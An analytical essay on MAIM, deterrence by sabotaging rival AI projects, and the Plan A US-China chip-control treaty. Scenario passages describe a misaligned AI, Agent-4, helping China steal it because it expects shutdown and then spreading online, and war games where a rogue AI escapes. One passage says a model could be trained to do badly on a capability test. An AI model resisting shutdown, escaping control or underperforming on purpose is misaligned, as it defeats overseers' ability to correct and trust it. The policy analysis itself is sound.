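Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney raise a different problem, salami slicing, in which a company automates its research in such small steps that its rival never has a good moment to object. METR estimates that Anthropic makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, which could be an early slice. If that speed-up grew by 10 percent a month, it would go from twofold to tenfold in about 17 months, and no single month would look like the start of a crisis.

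Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. Courts enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably", and no rival has blacked out the American power grid, although Washington has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. They accept that a threat to attack anyone who reaches "AGI" would be too vague. But they think that if talks fail, a state can use mild sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

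The power grid is a poor comparison because everybody notices a blackout. An attacker may be unsure how Washington would respond, but it knows Washington would find out. A company, however, could run a recursion for weeks without any foreign government noticing, and a vague threat is much less frightening to someone who expects to escape detection.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Satellites and trade records would make violations easier to spot. But companies have already built campuses that hold the equivalent of a million H100s, so a government that drew this line today would have to demand that its rival dismantle them.

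### Delay instead of defeat

Sabotage may slow a project without stopping it. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to the last good copy. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis knew of, including the one based on *AI 2027*, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Abecassis had yet to see a game in which spying, hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development, though the sample was small. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* that algorithms and chips would keep improving in the meantime, so eventually a project might not need a large data center.

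Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored several mild attacks and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

The value of a delay depends on what governments do with the extra time. Dean's forecast implies that the best cyber sabotage in *AI 2027* gains about three weeks. If a delay that short avoided only 4 percent of the expected loss, *d* would be 4 instead of 100. An attack with an even chance of success would then be worthwhile only if *r* was below 2, even for a government certain its rival was close. The same three weeks could be far more valuable in the last stage of treaty talks.

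Attackers may also run out of effective methods. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether repeated sabotage would still work after each side had used its most effective methods and strengthened its defenses. If not, MAIM would become less stable over time, but its proponents need it to last for years.

### Dispersed and hardened projects

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either country could carry out the threat on the necessary scale. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A project that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it. Wildeford and Delaney think a determined government could spread its training across many sites or move it underground.

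Hendrycks and Khoja answer by pointing to the weaknesses of AI projects described earlier, including the fragile supply of advanced chips. The chip supply is their best point, because a cut-off would hurt every American project, however widely its data centers were spread. But a cut-off would take months to make much difference. Bombing data centers would work faster, though an attacker would have to hit a great many of them.

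Threats of sabotage could also make sabotage less effective. If American companies took Chinese threats seriously, they would have reason to spread out their data centers, as the UAE considered doing after Iran's strikes, and the next attack would accomplish less. In a later essay for IAPS, Delaney lists one method that would work despite dispersal. Nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage electronics across the country and set AI development back by years, but a government that used them would be starting a nuclear war to avoid losing a technology race.

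Better protection won't deter every attack, however. Karl Mueller notes in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that an attack that has almost no downside is worth trying even when it will probably fail. If sabotage worked only one time in 20 but had an *r* of 0.5, it would be worth trying whenever the chance that the rival was close exceeded 10 percent.

### Retaliation up to nuclear war

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest weakness of MAIM is that the United States could deter China from attacking American data centers. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review warned that the country might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

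The RAND authors are more worried that China would attack anyway. They expect both governments to watch each other's research obsessively and misread it, producing what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which one government hides its best AI work, and the other mistakenly concludes that the work is at a particular data center and fires missiles at it.

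Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics have mistaken self-defense for aggression. In their view, a state that tries to gain complete power over its rivals has committed the hostile act, and sabotage is a proportionate response. They accept that few people see it this way yet, but they expect opinion to change as officials understand superintelligence better. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

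This argument might persuade neutral countries, but *r* depends on what the victim thinks. If Chinese missiles had just killed a company's staff, an American president would be unlikely to agree that the company's training run had been an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja's view could reduce retaliation only if both governments had accepted it beforehand.

Mueller thinks nuclear weapons would discourage a large attack on American AI but not a small or ambiguous one. Retaliation in kind may not deter much either, because a state that is losing the race might accept damage to its own weaker AI program in exchange for damaging the leader's. Governments would likely carry out a lot of hidden, low-level sabotage but no large attack until one of them is desperate.

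Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war. If American forces were already bombing Chinese bases in such a war, a Chinese attack on a data center in Texas would add less to the retaliation China faced, so *r* would fall. Delaney agrees that such attacks would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

### What a government gains by holding back

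Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argue that a government that halts its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. *C* in the earlier calculation of when racing pays was what a government loses if rivals wreck its project. If the government would have had to give up that project anyway, *C* is zero, so racing pays unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threat to especially dangerous methods such as a recursion, so a government would not have to give up AI altogether. It could keep its data centers, its companies' revenue and its ordinary research, all of which sabotage would put at risk. That makes *C* substantial. This reply works only if rivals spare states that hold back, and governments would learn not to count on that if rivals often attacked on false alarms.

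*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to show why fear of disaster may not be enough to stop a race. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*,

where *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *I* is the cost of the attack and *D* is the damage if it fails. With *π* at 90 percent and *I* at 1, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 lifts the threshold from 12 to 112. In the paper's AGI race, *D* disappears from the calculation. A government that waits is no safer, because its rival may cause the same catastrophe, so even an enormous *D* gives it no reason to wait. MAIM's proponents hope to restore such a reason by making the racer the one who suffers.

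*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers a more hopeful model. Two developers can each race or go more slowly, and each learns only after a delay that the other has gone back to racing. Let *α* be what a developer gains from a unit of its own progress, *β* what it loses from a unit of its rival's, *g* the slower speed as a fraction of racing speed, and *λ* roughly the extra risk of catastrophe from racing.

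- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), mutual restraint can't hold, however quickly the developers detect cheating.
- If *λ* is at least (1 − *g*) × *α*, restraint can hold however slowly they detect it.
- Between those values, restraint can hold only if they detect cheating soon enough.

With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 0.4 and *β* at 0.3, the two limits are 5 and 20 percent a year. Most people who worry about superintelligence but don't think disaster is certain would probably put the risk between those limits, where a mutual slowdown depends on fast detection. An outside evaluator such as METR could provide it by working inside the companies. However, mutual racing is also stable at every level of risk in this model. Two developers who would both prefer to slow down can keep racing because each expects the other to race. The developers in the model also care about profit, whereas governments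 may care more about power.

### The commitment problem

China might hold back from sabotage if it could trust the United States not to abuse superintelligence. But nobody can hold a rising state to its promises once it is strong, as Fearon argued in 1995.

An example shows how this can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off. Suppose the two countries dispute something worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total, and the United States will have superintelligence after the first year. If China attacks now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning everything, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. China can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from the war, and the United States can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. Both would prefer a deal that gave China 2.5 a year, because China would receive 25 and the United States would keep 75. But after the first year, nothing can make the United States keep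 to the deal. China can be sure only of what it receives in that year, which is at most 10. That is less than the 20 it can expect from war, so China attacks.

The American president might be sincere, but China would also have to trust every later president. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would still bind it once it had a decisive advantage. The United States could train American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. But it may not want to accept such a strict limit, and China would need some way to confirm that the limit was in place.

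Peace may not require complete trust. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that a credible American promise would be very difficult to make if China was confident that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and would use it. But real leaders would probably be unsure on both points, so modest reassurance might keep them from becoming afraid enough to start a war. In the example, if the United States gives China the full 10 in the first year and promises 2.5 a year afterwards, and China sees an even chance that the promise will be kept, peace is worth 10 + 0.5 × 22.5 = 21.25 to China, slightly more than war.

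In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this problem to argue against racing at all. A government that races because it expects superintelligence to bring decisive military power should expect its rivals to reach the same conclusion and consider fighting to stop it from getting there. The state leading the race may also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

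Under MAIM, rivals do not have to rely on the leader's promises because the leader's project stays vulnerable to sabotage, but the saboteur must still promise restraint. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China attacked American projects while continuing its own race, so China would have to show that it was holding back too.

### Fearon and the other political scientists

The example assumes that superintelligence would leave China with no bargaining power. Fearon rejects that assumption in his 2025 essay for Kreps and colleagues, part of a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He compares conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can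 win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. If China could still secure its 2.5 a year in this way, peace would be worth 25 to it and war only 20, so the commitment problem would disappear.

Fearon also complains that people who discuss AGI often give it whatever power their argument needs. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. He argues that if AGI might do anything physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere at once. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

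If Fearon is right, MAIM offers a dangerous solution to a problem that nuclear weapons have largely solved. The evidence on disarming strikes suggests that his case is strong for a short American lead over China. But it won't prevent a war if Chinese leaders disagree with him. Mueller therefore considers how the United States could discourage a frightened rival from attacking, whether or not its fear is justified. Washington could protect its AI projects, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure the rival. It can't do all of these fully, because a well-protected project is less reassuring. Mueller recommends getting better at tracing attacks, which has few drawbacks, and not exaggerating what AGI could do in war. He admits that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate because it attracts investors.

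Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race could shorten it. The collection's editors wonder whether competition would make transparency less likely. Brundage thinks speed makes companies neglect safety and security. He accepts that a coalition might have to threaten force in extreme cases, but only against a country that had violated clear safety standards. This condition would answer the red-line objection better than MAIM does, if the major powers could agree on the standards.

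Other RAND researchers want to replace the threat of sabotage with resilience. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and disperse and protect their own projects. Neither would let itself fall far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict without slowing American progress. Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will emerge in many small, uneven steps, so that no government faces a last chance to act. If superintelligence instead arrives within months of the first automated research staff, there may not be time to build the defenses, and a well-hidden project would alarm its rivals even more.

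The best evidence on this would come from Chinese officials, but the public debate about MAIM has been mostly American. Mazarr reports, from others' accounts, that Chinese experts generally expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to wide use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney thinks a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that current language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, which would make sabotage counterproductive. A Chinese government that thinks this way would hold back because it sees no reason to attack, not because MAIM deters it, and one alarming intelligence report could quickly change its mind.

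### Which facts would make sabotage stabilising

Assuming that the United States leads, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, Delaney puts the chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months at 60 percent. If that happened, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM is correct as a prediction. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China would carry out serious sabotage and the United States would not back down, so even on this fairly sympathetic estimate, two in five serious sabotage campaigns would lead to a dangerous confrontation.

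Whether MAIM would do better or worse than that depends on facts that governments can partly change.

| | Sabotage is more likely to keep the peace if | Sabotage is more likely to cause a war if |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Rivals can tell a recursion from ordinary research | Rivals have to guess what a data center is doing |
| Speed | A recursion takes a year or more | A recursion takes a few weeks |
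| Methods | Hacking can delay a project for months | Only missiles can delay it for long |
| Restraint | Rivals leave a state alone if it avoids a recursion | Rivals attack its projects anyway |
| Retaliation | Both governments treat limited sabotage as short of war | The victim treats it as an attack on the homeland |
| Nuclear weapons | Both governments trust theirs to survive | One government fears it is about to lose them |

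In December 2026, the last row is the most reassuring, because China has little reason to think American AI could soon destroy its nuclear forces. The row on methods is among the most worrying, because hackers have never publicly shown that they can delay a frontier AI project for months, while Iran's drones kept commercial data centers out of service for longer than that.

Governments could improve several of these conditions by lengthening the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to go secretly from permitted AI to something dangerous. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centers or chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. But an AI that could already automate research, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, would make the breakout time short even with few chips, so governments might have to delete it as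 well. Inspectors would find deletion much harder to verify than the scrapping of a warship, because someone could have kept a copy of the model.

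## Plan A: an agreement in place of sabotage

The AI Futures Project has written two more scenarios since *AI 2027*, and both lead to an agreement between the United States and China. In the first, foreign attacks and threats help bring about a treaty. The second, Plan A, recommends that the two governments jointly control AI chips so that neither has to rely on sabotaging the other.

### A race with several American companies

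At the start of 2026, the leading American companies looked closer together than *AI 2027* had assumed, so the follow-up by AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain two close American rivals. DeepCent trails by more than six months. As in *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2. It later steals Agent-4 too, with help from Agent-4, which expects OpenBrain to shut it down and wants a foreign ally.

The American government shuts Agent-4 down, but copies spread online and offer to help other countries resist American dominance. More than a dozen governments start using them, including those of Russia, Iran and India. Some hack American AI projects, and some threaten to bomb data centers. In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates, and Iran promises more attacks until the United States halts its AI progress. Russia and China warn that they might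 respond to further progress with nuclear weapons. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone force but then agrees to a treaty.

The leader stops after its rivals hack it, bomb it and threaten worse, which looks like a success for MAIM. But misaligned AI systems are stirring up the conflict, and the president's own AI advises a settlement because the misaligned systems don't fear retaliation as people do. Human governments might have behaved quite differently. Kokotajlo commented that the story felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, and that the United States might have kept racing or a world war might have started.

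Because nobody has finished developing the technology to verify the treaty, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute for the first few months and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies can only hope that undeclared chips make up less than 5 percent of the total.

### How Plan A would work

Plan A came out in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as the team's recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

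The story gives the American president four other options. Plan D lets the companies race. Plan C gives up a few months of the American lead for safety, and Plan B does the same while also sabotaging Chinese AI to keep China from overtaking. Plan S shuts AI development down. In the team's short versions of Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance, so the sabotage in Plan B is partly a result of that refusal.

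Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It has three main parts:

- **New chips.** Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The two governments would tell them to supply licensed customers only, and both would send auditors.
- **Existing chips.** Most are in data centers too large to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and add them to a shared register.
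- **Inspected sites.** Owners would move their chips to licensed data centers, where the other country's inspectors could install monitoring equipment and check that nobody had tampered with it.

Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they would pause with AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment.

Kokotajlo also wants companies to publish their training methods and live logs of their research, but not their customers' conversations. An inspector who came once a month would leave a company weeks to cheat between visits, and might not recognise a dangerous experiment disguised as safety work. A rival company reading the logs would have the expertise to recognise such an experiment and a motive to object.

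### The hidden 1.5 percent

The team estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It assumes that China hides the other 1.5 percent and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The team calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way.

In the scenario, China builds a secret data center under a hydroelectric power station. It holds smuggled chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, a third of what Colossus 2 has today. But by the start of 2029 the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, and roughly half of that capacity is used for AI research. The secret project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the computing power that the open projects could use if they raced.

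How much this slows the project depends on how heavily research relies on compute. Suppose, for illustration, that research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power *a*.

| Value of *a* | Time the secret project needs for one year of the open projects' racing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years |
| 0.5 | 14 years |
| 0.3 | 5 years |

The estimate of more than a decade is plausible if compute matters a great deal, but too optimistic if clever ideas can replace it. Kokotajlo answers that anyone who fears a small secret project should fear an open race even more, because if the secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in a few months. This is a good argument for making a deal, but the deal might still not last long enough to solve alignment.

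Publishing research helps a cheater too, because its secret project could copy every new method. Plan A limits this advantage by letting the number of chips grow faster than the algorithms improve.

Smuggling makes the 98.5 percent figure harder to reach. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Even if investigators found every legal chip, they would have to find more than 95 percent of the smuggled ones to miss only 1.5 percent of the total. The old chips will matter less as newer ones outnumber them, since 660,000 is a third of a percent of 200 million, but smuggling may also have grown. Kokotajlo worries that Beijing may not know where all the chips are, in which case it couldn't prove its good faith even if it wanted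 a deal.

The scenario gives a secret project less than a 10 percent chance of winning and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader of AI Futures Project objected that China would gain simply because the agreement slowed the United States. The reader has a point, since a secret project could be worthwhile as insurance even if it probably wouldn't win. But if the project were discovered, China could lose an agreement that lets its companies catch up with American ones openly.

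### Destroying data centers by prior consent

Plan A keeps a threat of force, which the team calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement collapsed, each country could destroy the data centers the other had built since signing. If those data centers survived, their chips would make a renewed race much faster. Kokotajlo gives the example of a world that is one year from superintelligence when countries sign the agreement in 2029, and perhaps one month away when it fails in 2033.

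The team suggests two ways to arrange this, preferably both. Chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. The countries could also put their data centers where the rival's troops could seize them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The staff would probably wreck the chips before the troops could take them, which would achieve the same thing. Kokotajlo thinks this is much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing in Northern Virginia.

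Like MAIM, the arrangement deliberately leaves AI projects open to attack, but both governments would have consented to it, and a kill switch would be far more reliable than hackers. Under the rule used earlier, an attack is worthwhile when *q* × *s* × *d* is greater than *r*. A working switch raises *s*, the chance of success, to nearly 1. But *r* now includes the loss of the attacker's own new data centers, because the victim would retaliate in kind. With *d* at 100 and *r* at 10, a government would use the switch if it saw more than a 10 percent chance of disaster. If its economy came to depend on AI and *r* rose to 60, the threshold would rise to 60 percent, so the threat would become less believable just as the compute it is meant to control became more dangerous.

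Tom Davidson makes a related criticism in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If nobody destroys the new chips when the deal fails, the race that follows will be faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. This added danger matters little to someone who already expects an uncontrolled race to kill everyone, but it could matter a great deal to someone who puts the risk at 10 percent. Davidson adds that companies would also have a stock of published but forbidden algorithms, which a cheater could start using almost at once.

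Kokotajlo accepts that a future president might call the other countries' bluff and go ahead. He thinks those countries would use the switch if they expected conquest or extinction, and that even if they didn't use it, a few years of slower, more open research would have helped. Davidson proposes stopping data center construction and letting algorithms improve instead, since a country that broke the deal would then need years to add chips. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but prefers his own version because governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm.

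He thinks a war over Taiwan is one way the agreement could break down. Both governments would audit TSMC's factories, among others, so Chinese inspectors would presumably check shipments on an island that Beijing claims. China would also be able to shut down many American data centers, and could threaten to do so if the United States came to Taiwan's defense. Washington could make the same threat in return. These threats might discourage both from fighting, but they would also bring AI into a crisis that began over something else.

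### Before verification works

The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten. OpenBrain's lead in *AI 2027* is only two or three months, so a race could be over before inspectors could install it.

Plan A therefore needs a temporary stage. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes a stage in which each country would declare its compute and all new training would stop, probably with checks that data centers were only running existing models. Those checks would have to be fairly detailed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that verifying totals, such as how much computation went into a model or what share of a data center's work was training, would not be enough.

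The plan could be most dangerous after each government has given its rival a list of its data centers but before it can prove what they are doing. Satellites already reveal the largest sites, so the list would help an attacker mainly by exposing smaller ones. A false alarm during this period could lead to the sort of attack the agreement was meant to prevent.

Much of this danger would disappear if the equipment were ready before the talks began. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost under $10 billion, and that later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. That is far less than it would cost to shut down 90 percent of the world's AI compute.

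The team has run about 100 war games, which suggest that governments are likely to act late. In quite a few of them, the United States and China agreed to a radical shutdown, usually after a dangerous AI had escaped. In about four games, most data centers had closed, but at least one of the two governments was still running a small secret project and a rogue AI was moving between stolen computers. The organisers ran out of time before anyone could see who would win.

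### Whether China would comply and America would sign

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign an agreement intending to cheat. Their article for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, came out in the same month as Plan A but doesn't discuss it. They expect American courts to make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore them. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind. They recommend that the United States go as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and expertise.

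Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a hacking campaign. (They say that Claude largely wrote this section of their article.) Their objection is strong against a treaty that bans military uses of AI, but weaker against Plan A, which starts by counting chips and monitoring training. They also emphasise that the United States and its allies control most of the important inputs. That concentration also makes joint control of the supply possible.

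Their historical argument is harder to answer. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing, so better inspections would not have helped. Plan A relies on the kill switch to deal with such violations, but the switch works only if a government is willing to accept the consequences of using it.

Agreements also lapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A therefore allows about a decade for its main work instead of stopping AI indefinitely. About ten of the war games began with both governments willing to try Plan A, and these went better on average. But in roughly two of them, the governments limited compute without looking at the research,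 made little progress on alignment, and lost control of AI after a new American administration lifted the limits.

Kokotajlo prefers to compare Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials cooperated constantly while Soviet spies stole atomic secrets. The alliance shows that rivals can work together without trusting each other. But Germany had already attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, and the alliance fell apart soon after Germany was defeated.

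The United States may be the harder country to persuade. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Friedman also argues that Beijing would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Kokotajlo replies that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute, and that negotiators could adjust the terms. He also thinks Americans have their own reasons to sign, including the danger that a president or company with the only superintelligence could end American democracy.

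He still thinks the United States, being ahead, is probably less likely than China to want a deal. Chinese leaders may not want one yet either, since they probably believe time is on their side and don't worry much about losing control of AI. He expects this to change if they conclude they can't catch up.

Kokotajlo has also come to think that the plan should have started with American regulation. The government could require companies to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. It would slow China too, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. The rule could also take effect before a treaty.

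### Do threats of sabotage help?

A threat of sabotage would give China leverage. In *AI 2027* the General Secretary offers concessions and the American president ignores him. If the president believed that China could delay OpenBrain by a year, an agreement would look more attractive. But the conclusion of the MAIM argument, as IAPS sets it out, is only that the United States won't develop superintelligence alone. Washington could give up an open project and still start a secret one, or spend the time improving its defenses.

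The same threat would make the agreement harder to verify, because companies that scattered and hid their chips for fear of attack would raise the hidden share above 1.5 percent. Actual sabotage could also close sites to inspectors, as the bombing of Iran did.

The threat of sabotage probably helps most if the government making it does not carry it out and says clearly that it will accept inspections instead. A campaign of attacks might frighten Washington into talks, as in the scenario with several companies, but it could just as easily end them. Plan A avoids the choice between threatening and attacking by making the threat part of the agreement, but this does not help get the first signature.

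### Can anyone define the limit?

Any such agreement needs a way to tell when an AI has become too capable, and MAIM's red lines have the same problem. To set a shared ceiling on capability, both governments would have to accept the same measure. One simple candidate is perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options for the next piece of text. A treaty would need a simple measure that gives a single number, as perplexity does.

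But perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, and a company could game it by training a model to do badly on the test. A limit on perplexity would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at a task such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while building the kind of AI its rivals fear most.

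Chips are easier to count, but a limit on chips gets looser as algorithms improve. Plan A would combine chip counts with published research and leave the final decision to regulators. Kokotajlo worries most that the regulators will approve something dangerous. His example is a new method that lets AI learn continuously on the job, which might break existing safety techniques without crossing any threshold in the agreement. If Chinese regulators judged the method safe and American regulators did not, the United States could threaten tariffs or, as a last resort, use the kill switch.
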